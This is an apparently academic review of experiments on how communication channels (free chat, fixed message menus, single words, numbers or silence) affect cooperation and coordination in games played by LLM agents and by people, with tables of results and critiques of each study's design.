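*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* covers two games, a Prisoner's Dilemma scored in penalties and the Battle of the Sexes. Two GPT-4o agents or two Llama 4 Maverick agents played each game in English, Arabic or Vietnamese. The researchers told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish, but did not tell it its partner's personality. When communication was allowed, the agents exchanged messages before every move. In repeated games, these messages were typically several hundred characters long. The researchers ran each combination of settings ten times.

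| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma, with talk | Battle of the Sexes, with talk |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Lower penalties in Arabic and mostly in English, higher in Vietnamese | Equal or higher rewards in Vietnamese, often slightly lower in English and Arabic |
| GPT-4o | Slightly higher penalties in all three languages | Less coordination than in silence |

The paper's conclusion that communication fosters cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma holds only for Llama, and not in every language. Llama's higher penalties in Vietnamese were still lower on average than its penalties in the other two languages.

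In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4o agents that couldn't exchange messages almost always chose different options at first. They reached moderate coordination over ten rounds, presumably by reacting to each other's past moves. Agents that could talk improved only slightly. The messages may have distracted them from the pattern of moves, or both agents may have politely given way at the same time. The paper analyzes only the messages' length and most frequent words, which isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. The results for this game also vary widely, and the paper shows the effects in charts without exact figures.

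Buscemi and colleagues later found that free text in one-shot games raised cooperation between two selfish agents in some cases, even when defecting was the dominant choice. It reduced cooperation in mixed pairs, to as little as 27% in the Stag Hunt. The reduction could occur because a selfish agent's message reveals that it is unlikely to cooperate, which gives a cooperative partner good reason to hunt hare. In that case, talk would lower the cooperation rate but could save the cooperative partner from a payoff of 0.

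### What a comparison with silence leaves open

These comparisons can't show whether the agents needed free text, because they compare it only with silence. In Seyedin and colleagues' experiment, free text raised the cooperation rate from 59% to 92%. A menu with one entry for each contribution from 0 to 20 might have produced the same increase, which would mean that the added richness of free text contributed nothing, or it might have produced no increase, which would mean that the whole effect depended on free text.

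People may need to say very little to cooperate. When participants in the study by Anwar and Georgalos chatted with each other, they cooperated 76% of the time, even though the median message was two words long and 97% of the messages contained no rule for future rounds. They used the free-text channel much like a short menu. Participants who chatted with GPT-5.2 reasoned more about payoffs, possibly because it wrote long strategic messages.

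GovSim suggests a larger role for explanation. The agents needed to agree on a catch limit, which they could have done by exchanging a single number. But when Piatti and colleagues asked models individually how much to harvest, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. Such agents may need someone to work out the right number before they can agree on it. The researchers then added one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the resource would shrink if everyone harvested more than a stated amount. Groups survived four months longer on average. They could already talk before this change, so their own free text had evidently not supplied everything the added sentence did.

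Adding a channel also changes the prompt and has agents write more, which could raise cooperation even if no message reached another agent. A researcher could test this by letting agents write messages but secretly not delivering them.

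## In the same game, does free text beat shorter or fixed messages?

Two experiments with people compared free chat with ready-made messages in the same game, and chat achieved things that the ready-made messages could not. Experiments with LLM agents have given less consistent results, and the better channel varies with the model, the assigned personalities and the number of rounds.

### Where chat succeeded and ready-made messages failed

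In *An Experimental Study on the Effects of Communication, Credibility, and Clustering*, Charness, Feri and colleagues made the Stag Hunt harder in two ways. The first was to add a third move, C. Moves A and B form an ordinary Stag Hunt, with A as hare and B as stag. Two players who both choose C earn the highest combined payoff, but a player who chooses C alone gets nothing. A pays more than C whatever the partner does, so, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to choose C shouldn't convince anyone who thinks the other player cares only about money.

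They also placed the players in networks of eight, with each player linked to four neighbours. For 90 seconds before choosing a move, some players could chat freely with their neighbours, some could show them the letter A, B or C and change it at any time, and others had no channel. The computer then paired each player with one neighbour at random, so a player who chose C had to risk being paired with any of the four. This was repeated for 40 periods, with new groups each time.

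In every version, some players tried C in the early periods. Without messages, these attempts soon died out, and letters slowed the decline only a little. Efficient play ended up below 20% in both cases but stayed well above 90% with chat.

The same letters raised cooperation considerably in the three-move game when players exchanged them only with the person they were about to play. They also worked well in an ordinary Stag Hunt, which has no move C. They failed only when players faced both an unknown partner and a temptation to abandon the efficient move.

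One possible reason is that a letter shows neighbours only what the sender plans to do. In a chat, players can also explain what they have heard from other people and why they would give up the extra payoff. Charness and colleagues attribute the difference to credibility. Their model predicts that people will find free-form messages more believable than ready-made ones, and the credibility indicator they built from the data was consistent with this.

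Chat worked better in one type of network than in the other. In the first type, half of the possible pairs among a player's neighbours had links to each other, and in the second, none did. Each player also had three people out of direct reach. In the network without such clusters, each of those three people had links to all four of the player's neighbours, but in the clustered network to only two. Suppose that a player proposes C and each neighbour passes the idea on with a probability of 1/2. The chance that a given distant player hears it from at least one of them is

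$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 \approx 94\% \quad \text{without clusters and} \quad 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = 75\% \quad \text{with them.}$$

This is a simplified version of the model that Charness and colleagues used to predict the difference. It suggests that a channel's value depends partly on how quickly a good idea can spread through it.

*Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination* (Brandts and Cooper, 2025) studies a repeated game played in fixed groups of one manager and two subordinates. Everyone gains if the subordinates coordinate, but the two prefer different outcomes. The best outcome for the group changes over time, and only the subordinates know which it is. Each has a reason to lie about it. The group can always settle for a safe outcome, which uses the same actions every time and pays the subordinates equally but doesn't make use of what they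 know.

With no channel, the subordinates had to choose their own actions and often failed to coordinate, so the group earned less than the safe outcome would have paid. For groups that could communicate, the table compares total earnings with the safe outcome.

| Who chooses the actions | Who may talk | Structured messages | Free chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subordinates | The subordinates, to each other | Below the safe outcome | About the same |
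| The subordinates | The manager, who gives them advice | Below the safe outcome | No better than the safe outcome |
| The manager | The subordinates report to the manager; in the chat, all three talk | About the same | Above it, with roughly half of the possible gain |

Free chat beat structured messages both when the subordinates decided together and when the manager decided, but only free chat with the manager deciding made good use of the subordinates' knowledge. Advice from the manager was less useful. Over chat, it led to more efficient coordination but also to more failures to coordinate at all.

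The manager's success with chat contradicts the standard theory, which predicts that subordinates' reports will carry no information. With structured messages, subordinates lied more when lying paid more, and they often distorted the truth slightly instead of telling the most profitable lie. When they could chat and a manager was in charge, they almost never lied, even when a lie would have paid well.

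Brandts and Cooper then built a richer menu to see which feature of chat was responsible. It copied several features of conversation. For example, players could send messages at any time, the manager could ask for the truth, and one subordinate could challenge the other's report. Groups with this menu earned no more than groups with the simple one, and lying fell by less than half as much as it had with chat. Writing freely seems to make people more honest, but Brandts and Cooper leave open why.

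### One word or a whole sentence

Lorè and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, compared a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each LLM agent could send a sentence before every move with one in which it could send only a single word. They used four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pairs of agents played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. They ran 100 games for each model under each of six descriptions of the situation, such as a business deal or a matter between friends.

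Their measure is easy to misread, because it captures how steady play is and says nothing about how much the agents cooperate. They first calculated the average cooperation rate in each round, $c_t$. They then drew a smooth curve through the ten averages and measured how far the real values strayed from the curve's values, $\hat{c}_t$:

$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10}(c_t - \hat{c}_t)^2}.$$

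The error is 0 if all agents always cooperate or all always defect. If they switch together between cooperating and defecting every round, the curve runs near the middle and the error is about 0.524.

That value helps to explain one result. Lorè and Heydari repeated the experiment with the models' random sampling switched off. Silent agents using Granite 3.3 8B had an error of 0.5236 under all six descriptions, and those using Qwen 2.5 7B did under five. These agents were almost certainly switching their move every round. When they could send a sentence, the error fell to 0 in nine of the eleven cases. The messages evidently stopped the switching, but the agents could have settled on either action. With the payoffs given earlier, steady cooperation would have raised their average from 2 points per round to 3, while steady defection would have lowered it to 1.

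With random sampling on, a one-word message steadied play almost as much as a sentence. The table shows the reduction in error compared with silence, averaged over the six descriptions. A negative number means play became less steady.

| Model | Reduction with a sentence | Reduction with one word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.256 | 0.245 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.240 | 0.241 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 0.022 | −0.018 |
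| Gemma 2 9B | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| Average | 0.134 | 0.124 |

Both channels had large effects on the two erratic models and small effects on the two that were already steady.

Lorè and Heydari also placed 50 agents on networks of three different shapes and let each agent send one message to all its neighbours. Compared with silence, sentences made play significantly steadier in four of the twelve combinations of model and network shape and had no significant effect in the other eight. One-word messages made play steadier in two combinations, both with Falcon, and less steady in three. Lorè and Heydari suggest that a word without context adds noise, and that silence may be better than a very narrow channel.

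The evidence for this advice is weak. The three harmful effects are small, between 0.011 and 0.024, so cooperation strayed from its curve by an extra one to two percentage points. By comparison, messages steadied Qwen and Granite by about 25 points in pairs. The experiment used only ten networks per model, too few to detect such small differences reliably. It also made 24 comparisons with silence without correcting for their number, so about one significant result would be expected by chance.

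### Natural language or bare numbers

Buscemi and colleagues compared natural language, messages of ten numbers and silence in four games. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, they used Harmony, in which cooperating always gives the higher payoff, and Snowdrift, in which two drivers are stuck behind a pile of snow. Each driver would like the other to clear it, but would rather clear it alone than stay stuck. Each agent again had a cooperative or selfish personality and didn't know its partner's.

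In the first version of their study, from January 2026, Buscemi and colleagues tested only GPT-4o and reported that natural language usually led to more cooperation than numbers in repeated games. The Snowdrift payoffs in that version were 5, 3, 1 and 0, ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so it didn't really test Snowdrift. The October version corrected these payoffs and added Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. With more models, the advantage of natural language no longer looks general.

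The table shows the largest differences between natural language and the alternatives. The figures are cooperation rates, taken from the last round in ten-round games.

| Model | Game | Personalities | Rounds | Natural language | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prisoner's Dilemma | One selfish | 10 | 53% | 19%, numbers |
| Mistral Large | Harmony | Both selfish | 10 | 30% | 0%, all other conditions |
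| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both selfish | 1 | 2% | 53%, numbers |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Stag Hunt | Both selfish | 1 | 4% | 59%, numbers |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Stag Hunt | One selfish | 1 | 37% | 88%, all other conditions |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both selfish | 1 | 33% | 74%, all other conditions |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both selfish | 10 | 18% | 96%, numbers |

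In the table, "other conditions" include silence, and "numbers" includes random numbers in ten-round games. Buscemi and colleagues chose these comparisons to illustrate particular claims, so they show how large the differences can be, not how large they typically are. Even so, the effect of natural language reverses between models. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it looks like the best choice for GPT-4o, but almost any other condition looks better for DeepSeek.

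The agents' personalities matter because two cooperative agents have little room to improve. With natural language, they cooperated at least 98% of the time in every one-shot game. The large differences appear mostly when at least one agent is selfish.

Repetition can also reverse the effect of natural language for a single model. In the one-shot Stag Hunt, GPT-4o pairs with one selfish agent cooperated 52% of the time without messages and 35% with natural language. In the repeated version, these pairs cooperated more with natural language than in any other condition. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with natural language, repetition raised cooperation between two selfish Claude agents from 2% to 50% but lowered it between two selfish DeepSeek agents from 33% to 18%.

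The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in this study was unusual, however, because the prompt told agents that only the penalty from the last round would count, and they knew which round that was. Since penalties in the first nine rounds didn't count, moves in those rounds were themselves a form of cheap talk. A silent pair could use them to signal to each other before the last round, so the "silent" condition allowed much more communication here than in the one-shot game.

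The instructions also varied with the channel. The prompts for natural language and for number messages included an instruction to stay in character, but the prompts for no messages and for random numbers didn't. In the Stag Hunt with one selfish agent, GPT-4o's cooperation fell from 52% without messages to about 35% with either natural language or number messages, but it didn't fall with random numbers. The instruction might explain part of the drop by reminding the selfish agent to be selfish. It can't explain why Claude responded so differently to language and to numbers, since both prompts included it. Instructions to be convincing and to treat the scenario as real might have contributed to that difference, since only the natural-language prompt included them.

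Even meaningless text can change what a model does. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperative Mistral agents cooperated 59% of the time when a computer program supplied random numbers as their messages, compared with 95% in other conditions. In repeated games, by contrast, Claude cooperated more with any messages, including random ones, than with none. So when cooperation differs between two channels, what the agents told each other may explain only part of the difference.

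Buscemi and colleagues also warn that restricting agents to numbers doesn't rule out coordination that people would find hard to read.

### Shorter messages or fewer messages

A designer can also narrow a free-text channel by limiting how long messages are or how often agents send them. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested both limits with four models, four tasks adapted from research on human teamwork, and two types of prompt. The basic prompt gave each agent a persona and the rules. The other added advice from theories of collaboration, such as keeping track of what teammates know.

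In the investment game DayTrader, three agents decide in each of 30 rounds whether to invest privately or in a group fund. A private investment always doubles. The group fund can return more in total, but as in a public goods game, all three agents share the return, including any who didn't contribute. In almost every round, the top earner also gets a bonus, which adds to the temptation to invest privately.

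The agents held a discussion after every five rounds. In the restricted version, an agent had to take at least five actions between messages, but Chen and colleagues didn't shorten the messages. Six of the eight restricted groups sent exactly 18 messages, which is what three agents would send if each spoke once in each of six discussions. The restriction seems to have kept agents from replying within a discussion.

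| Model | Basic prompt, normal channel | Basic prompt, fewer messages | Added advice, normal channel | Added advice, fewer messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.2% | 0% | 82.9% | 5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0% | 0% | 56.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.5% | 0% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 83.1% | 6.7% |

The percentages are the share of investments that went to the group fund. The table doesn't support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that fewer messages lowered cooperation in all four models. With the basic prompt, Qwen and Claude never invested in the fund even on the normal channel, so nearly all of the decline comes from Llama. With the added advice, Llama and Claude fell sharply, while Qwen rose by 26 percentage points.

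These figures may also rest on very few games. In a CollabSim task where three agents vote on a candidate, every accuracy score is 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, which is what a single group of three would produce. In another task, with the basic prompt, Llama and Qwen have identical results in four of the five conditions, which looks like a copying error. The drop from 61.2% to 0% is large, but the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the result.

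More discussion doesn't always help the group. In one failed game, agents used the channel to agree not to cooperate. They assured each other that they would all invest privately, because the guaranteed return was too good to risk on the fund.

Chen and colleagues limited the length of messages instead of their frequency in the Map Task, where one agent sees a route on a map and describes it to another, who has to draw it. With a limit of six words per message, accuracy averaged 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 across all models and prompts, compared with 0.39 with the normal channel. Agents sent more messages under the limit in six of the eight combinations of model and prompt. GPT-5.5 with the basic prompt, for example, went from 12 messages to 43 and drew slightly more accurate routes. Accuracy changed much more in some combinations than on average, and for Claude with the added advice it fell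 from 0.72 to 0.36. But the overall result suggests that agents can often make up for short messages by sending more of them.

### Which differences hold up

A richer channel usually gives agents more words to choose from, room for longer messages and often more chances to reply, and any of these could explain a better result.

Players in the network experiment by Charness and colleagues had the same 90 seconds and the same neighbours whether they used a three-letter menu or chat, but those who chatted could also write longer messages and repeat themselves. The experiment is strong evidence that chat as a whole beats the menu in a hard game, but it doesn't identify which feature of chat made the difference. Brandts and Cooper added features of conversation to their menu and found no improvement in earnings, which makes it less likely that extra turns alone explain the success of chat. A menu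 with different sentences might still have worked, because theirs may have left out one that matters.

Lorè and Heydari's comparison of words with sentences is the best controlled of the experiments with LLM agents. Agents sent the same number of messages in both versions, and when they played in pairs, the shorter messages steadied play about as well as the sentences. That result may not hold for cooperation rates or larger models. The comparison of natural language with numbers also kept the number of messages constant, but it changed the instructions as well as the vocabulary. In DayTrader, only the number of messages changed, so its results are evidence about the value of replies, not free text.

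None of these experiments gave LLM agents a menu of ready-made sentences, so only the human experiments directly compare chat with a menu. A better test would give the same model either a menu or free text, allow either one message or several, and keep the rest of the prompt the same. This would show whether free text helps more than a menu even when agents using the menu can reply to each other.

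The table lists the comparisons, with a winner only where the result points to one.

| Game | Channels compared | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and colleagues: three-move Stag Hunt on a network, people | Chat, letters, silence | Efficient play above 90% with chat and below 20% otherwise | Chat |
| Brandts and Cooper: manager decides, people | Chat, structured messages | Chat gains about half of what is possible beyond the safe outcome; structured messages gain nothing | Chat |
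| Brandts and Cooper: subordinates decide and talk to each other, people | Chat, structured messages, silence | Chat matches the safe outcome; the others fall below it | Chat |
| Lorè and Heydari: repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs | One sentence, one word, silence | Average error falls by 0.134 with a sentence and 0.124 with a word | Both beat silence on steadiness; little between them |
| Lorè and Heydari: repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on networks | One sentence, one word, silence | Sentences steady play in 4 of 12 cases; words steady it in 2 and unsettle it in 3 | Sentences, on weak evidence |
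| Buscemi and colleagues: Prisoner's Dilemma, 10 rounds, GPT-4o, one selfish agent | Natural language, numbers | 53% and 19% cooperation | Natural language |
| Buscemi and colleagues: Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 round, Claude Haiku 4.5, both selfish | Natural language, numbers | 2% and 53% cooperation | Numbers |
| Buscemi and colleagues: Prisoner's Dilemma, 10 rounds, DeepSeek-V3, both selfish | Natural language, numbers | 18% and 96% cooperation | Numbers |
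| Chen and colleagues: DayTrader | Normal free text, less frequent free text | Fewer messages lower cooperation in 5 of 8 cases, raise it in 1 and leave it at 0% in 2 | Normal free text, on weak evidence |
| Chen and colleagues: Map Task | Normal free text, six-word messages | Average accuracy of 0.39 and 0.38 | None |

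## Is it the richness of the channel or the content of the message that matters?

Free text is richer than a menu of intended moves, and people also use it to say things the menu leaves out. When free text produces more cooperation, either difference could be the cause. One way to test which one matters is to add the missing content to the menu and see whether free text still produces more cooperation.

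### Adding a reason to the menu

Dugar and Shahriar (2018), in *Restricted and free-form cheap-talk and the scope for efficient coordination*, compared a fixed menu of messages with free text in Stag Hunt games played by people. Players whose menu only let them announce an intended move reached the efficient outcome no more often than players who couldn't communicate. Players with free text reached it more often, and most of them gave a reason for choosing the efficient move. Dugar and Shahriar therefore added a reason to the menu and ran the experiment again.

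| Channel | What players could say | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Baseline |
| Menu of intentions | Which move they intended to make | No better than silence |
| Menu with a reason | An intention or a reason for the efficient move | As good as free text |
| Free text | Anything | Better than silence |

The two menus differ very little in richness. Adding a third sentence to the menu raises its capacity from 1 bit to about 1.6 bits, while even a short free-text message can carry hundreds. Yet that sentence produced all of the improvement, with no further gain from free text.

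Standard theory doesn't explain why the reason helped. A player who plans to hunt hare but wants the other to hunt stag can give a reason as easily as state an intention, so Aumann's objection applies to both. One explanation is that players doubted whether their partner understood the game. A player who says that both would earn most from stag probably understands this, and saying it also informs a partner who hadn't noticed.

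Bare intentions have worked much better in other experiments. Charness's marked slips worked well, and so did the single letters that Charness, Feri and colleagues tested in a Stag Hunt on a network. Blume, Kriss and Weber (2025), in *Pre-play communication with forgone costly messages*, say that earlier experiments regularly produced efficient coordination when players had to send a free message. Payoff differences may explain some of the variation in results, as they did between Clark and colleagues' two Stag Hunts. Stating an intention can therefore be enough in some Stag Hunts, and adding a reason can help in others where it isn't.

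Blume and colleagues also found that a channel can matter even when hardly anyone uses it. When they made messages optional and charged for them, even a small charge sharply reduced the number sent, but players could still coordinate efficiently about as often. Players may have drawn conclusions from a partner's decision not to pay for a message, a form of what game theorists call forward induction, in which case staying silent on an open channel can also convey information.

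### Promises, threats and requests

Two menus of the same size can have very different effects. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University tested this with 354 people in a game between a buyer and a seller. The buyer pays a high or low price, and the seller sees the price before delivering high or low quality. The buyer's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
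| High price | 100, 100 | −100, 200 |
| Low price | 250, −50 | 50, 50 |

The seller earns 100 more from low quality at either price. A buyer who expects this pays the low price, and both get 50 instead of 100. Participants played ten rounds, with a new random partner each time.

In one version, the seller could send the promise "If you pay a high price, I will choose high quality" or leave the message blank. In another, the only message was a threat to answer a low price with low quality. Pairs cooperated, meaning they chose a high price and high quality, 32% of the time with promises available and 15% with threats. Cooperation with threats was not statistically significantly higher than with silence.

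Sellers also left the message blank more often when they could only send a threat. But this explains little of the gap, because cooperation followed about 34% of promises and only about 19% of threats. Buyers learned nothing new from the threat, since a seller who has received a low price earns more from low quality anyway. The promise, by contrast, commits the seller to something against their interest.

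Another experiment compared messages announcing the sender's own move with messages requesting a move from the receiver. In a Stag Hunt, the two kinds of message led to similar behaviour. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, people asked for cooperation more readily than they promised it, and they more often acted against their own message when it was a request. The kind of message seems to matter most when cooperating goes against the sender's interest.

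### Messages that people write themselves

The Shanghai experiment also provides the strongest evidence that content isn't the only thing that matters. In a third version, sellers wrote their own messages. In a fourth, they chose from ten messages drawn at random from the 355 that sellers wrote in the free-text version, or left the message blank. Buyers knew whether the seller had written the message or only chosen it.

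Overall, pairs cooperated significantly less with borrowed messages than with free text, and at about the same rate as with the single fixed promise. If free text worked because of what people say in it, the borrowed messages should have worked about as well as the originals. The table covers only the cases in which the seller's message contained a promise. The last column and the 34% are calculated from the reported rates.

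| How the seller made the promise | Buyers who paid the high price | Pairs that cooperated | Promises kept after a high price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed sentence | 54% | 34% | 64% |
| Chosen from a list of ten | 54% | 37% | 69% |
| Written by the seller | 68% | 52% | 76% |

A buyer who pays the high price gains 100 if the seller keeps the promise and loses 100 otherwise, while the low price is almost certain to bring 50. If $q$ is the probability that the seller keeps the promise, the high price is worth paying when

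$$100q - 100(1-q) \ge 50, \quad \text{or} \quad q \ge 0.75.$$

Self-written promises were just reliable enough to believe. Buyers who trusted the other two kinds lost money on average compared with paying the low price. It was therefore sensible for buyers to trust self-written promises more, even though these were only 7 to 12 percentage points more reliable.

The sellers who chose messages from a list made promises and mentioned honesty about as often as those who wrote their own, but the same content led to less cooperation when it came from the list.

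The researchers explain this with a model in which people feel worse about breaking a promise that sounds sincere. A seller who accepts the high price and delivers low quality saves 100 but pays a fixed cost $\omega$ for lying and a guilt cost $\theta S$. Here $S$ is the sincerity of the message, and $\theta$ is how prone the seller is to guilt. The seller keeps the promise if

$$\theta S + \omega \ge 100.$$

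Suppose $\theta$ and $\omega$ are both 20. The penalty to this seller for breaking a stock promise with a sincerity of 1 is only 40, so the seller breaks it. The seller keeps a promise with a sincerity of 4 or more. Free text could then help without giving the buyer more facts, because it lets a seller write a promise that would be too uncomfortable to break.

This model fits the result only if a sentence becomes less sincere when the sender picks it from a list. The researchers had 48 people rate the sincerity of the self-written messages, and higher ratings went with more cooperation from both buyers and sellers. But the raters didn't judge the same sentences as choices from a list, so the ratings show that some content works better than other content without testing whether authorship affects sincerity.

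With a fixed list of messages, the receiver also can't see what a sender would have said unprompted. When the only message available was a single fixed promise, sellers promised high quality 91% of the time, so the promise did little to help buyers tell honest sellers from dishonest ones. People reveal more when they choose their own words. Turmunkh and colleagues (2019) found that players on a high-stakes television game show who made conditional or implicit statements about cooperating were less likely to cooperate. A sender limited to a fixed promise can't hedge in this way, so the listener can't use hedging as a clue.

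Two features of the design weaken the comparison. The researchers ran the sessions with borrowed messages in November 2020, after collecting the self-written ones, and participants may have differed between the two periods. Sellers may also have found that none of their ten messages expressed quite what they wanted to say. Still, the result agrees with earlier work. Charness and Dufwenberg found in 2006 that free-form promises significantly raised both trust and trustworthiness in a one-shot trust game in which one player's action stayed hidden. In 2010 they tested the ready-made line "I promise to choose Roll", where Roll was the trustworthy move, and found that it raised trustworthiness only moderately.

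Charness and Dufwenberg's comparison doesn't separate authorship from content, because people who wrote freely could add explanations or friendly remarks to the promise. The borrowed messages in Shanghai kept those extras but still worked less well, so authorship is a more likely cause. Lundquist and colleagues (2009) found a similar pattern in lies about facts. In a hiring game, low-skilled applicants overstated their ability more often when they used ready-made messages than when they wrote their own.

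A message can also work by creating a relationship between two people. Mohlin and Johannesson (2008) studied a game in which one person decides how much money to give to another, who can only send a message. They used messages from a third party to separate the effect of the words from the effect of personal contact. They found that messages increased giving and that the two effects contributed about equally to the increase.

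### What one sentence does to small models

Small LLMs gain a lot from a sentence of free text, but for different reasons than economists give for people. Lorè and colleagues ran 19,200 pairs of agents through ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift, Stag Hunt or Harmony game. They used the same four models as Lorè and Heydari, and six descriptions of the situation. In half of the pairs, each agent sent one short sentence before every move. The instructions told agents not to reveal their next move, which is the only thing a menu of intentions lets them communicate.

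Averaged over all models and games, messages reduced the share of rounds in which agents switched actions from 63.8% to 18.9%. The 63.8% rate is too high for random play, because an agent that cooperates with a fixed probability $p$, independently in each round, switches with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. Without messages, most agents that used Qwen or Granite alternated between cooperation and defection in every round.

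The table shows how switching and cooperation changed when agents could send messages.

| Model | Switching | Cooperation, Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation, Snowdrift | Cooperation, Stag Hunt | Cooperation, Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% → 11% | 44% → 91% | 50% → 92% | 48% → 92% | 50% → 94% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% → 18% | 48% → 76% | 50% → 81% | 57% → 86% | 53% → 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% → 17% | 72% → 82% | 70% → 82% | 91% → 92% | 93% → 94% |
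| Falcon 3 7B | 37% → 29% | 70% → 80% | 77% → 83% | 87% → 86% | 86% → 86% |

Agents became steadier mostly by settling on cooperation. The share of rounds in which both agents cooperated rose by 26 to 30 percentage points in every game. For example, it rose from 42% to 72% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 56% to 83% in the Stag Hunt. Average payoffs also rose.

The gains were oddly similar. In Harmony, cooperating always earns more points, so an agent needs no promise or reassurance to cooperate. Yet Qwen agents that couldn't talk cooperated only half the time and earned 2.4 of a possible 5 points per round. They earned 4.7 when they could talk. Since this game poses no problem of trust, the channel probably corrected a fault in how the model played repeated games, which may also explain much of the gain in the other games.

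Gemma and Falcon, which rarely alternated, fit the usual theory somewhat better. Messages made no real difference to how often they cooperated in Harmony, but raised it by about 10 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where future rounds give players something to agree on. In the Stag Hunt, they already cooperated about 90% of the time without talking, so messages had little room to increase cooperation.

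The effect also depended on how Lorè and colleagues described the game. Of 96 combinations of model, game and description, messages significantly reduced switching in 71 and increased it in five. All five increases involved Gemma or Falcon, in games described as between friends or between colleagues on a team.

The cooperative action was always called A and always came first in the instructions, which could have inflated the rise in cooperation. A preference for A can't explain why silent agents alternated, but it could help explain why agents that stopped alternating settled on cooperation. Rerunning the games with the labels swapped would test this.

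### Replacing the message with something else

To find out which aspects of a message mattered, Lorè and colleagues reused games in which agents had talked. For each decision, they kept the earlier conversation and moves and replaced only the text shown just before the move. They then obtained the model's probability of cooperating and used these probabilities to calculate how likely its choices in two consecutive rounds were to differ.

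The experiment tested the partner's real message, the agent's own message and a dummy text of four plain facts, such as that the sky is blue. It also varied the label that gave each text's source. The figures below are percentage-point reductions in the chance of switching, compared with no text. A negative figure means more switching.

| Text shown before the move | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
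|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own message, labelled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, labelled as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Agent's own message, labelled as its own | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Dummy text, labelled as unrelated | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Dummy text, labelled as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

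Qwen provides the clearest case that content matters, but most of the measured effect comes from the harm done by the dummy text used for comparison. A real message steadied Qwen by 21 points more than dummy text in the same format, and by only 5.5 points more than dummy text labelled as unrelated. The other 15.6 points reflect the destabilising effect of the unlabelled text, which made Qwen's partner appear to answer a question about strategy with a remark about the sky.

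In the other models, the partner's message steadied play no more than unrelated facts did, provided that the facts didn't seem to come from the partner. Both steadied Falcon's play by 4 to 5 points, and neither helped Gemma. In Granite, the facts helped slightly, while the partner's message had no effect. All four models became less steady when the facts seemed to come from the partner, so the apparent source of the text affected their play.

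The table is compatible with the fall in Granite's switching from 92% to 18%, because the replay removed only the latest message and left all the earlier ones in the conversation, along with the moves they had led to. Granite's improvement could come from that accumulated history or from having to write its own message, but evidently not from a single round's message.

Lorè and colleagues also divided the chance of switching into two parts. If an agent cooperates with probability $p$ in one round and $q$ in the next, the chance that its two choices differ is

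$$\underbrace{(q-p)^2}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Drift is high when the agent changes its mind between rounds, and uncertainty is high when it can't make up its mind within a round. Three examples show the difference:

| Chance of cooperating in each round | Drift | Uncertainty | Chance of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, then 60% | 0 | 0.48 | 48% |
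| 90%, then 10% | 0.64 | 0.18 | 82% |
| 95%, then 95% | 0 | 0.095 | 9.5% |

For Qwen, unrelated dummy text reduced uncertainty by 6.4 points but drift by only 1.0, while the partner's message reduced uncertainty by 8.7 points and drift by 4.2. Even unrelated text made Qwen more decisive, but the partner's message also helped it stay with the same choice. In Gemma and Granite, the partner's message also reduced uncertainty but increased drift enough to cancel the benefit.

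### The same words after different moves

In a further test, Lorè and colleagues replaced the partner's message with one of two fixed sentences, in which the partner stated that it intended either to pursue the mutually beneficial outcome or to put its own highest possible score first. The researchers also changed the record of the partner's last move. The sentences have 10 and 11 words, so this test varies content while keeping length almost constant.

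The table shows how many percentage points the selfish sentence added to the chance of switching, compared with the friendly one.

| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +3.2 | −3.6 |
| Falcon | +39.8 | −0.8 |
| Gemma | +11.9 | −24.3 |
| Granite | +19.9 | −12.7 |

After cooperation, the selfish sentence made play less steady in every model. After defection, the friendly sentence unsettled play more, although the difference in Falcon was tiny. Agents may become unsure what to do when a partner's words don't match its behaviour. In support of this, most of the effect in all four models came from uncertainty rather than drift. A friendly message from a partner that has just defected may therefore do little good, and agents that play steadily after a selfish message could well be defecting steadily.

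Falcon's result also shows that the earlier comparison with dummy text can't rule out an effect of content, because an unusual message may do a lot of damage even if a typical one adds little. On average, real messages steadied Falcon no more than a few facts about the sky did, but replacing a friendly sentence with a selfish one changed its chance of switching by 40 percentage points.

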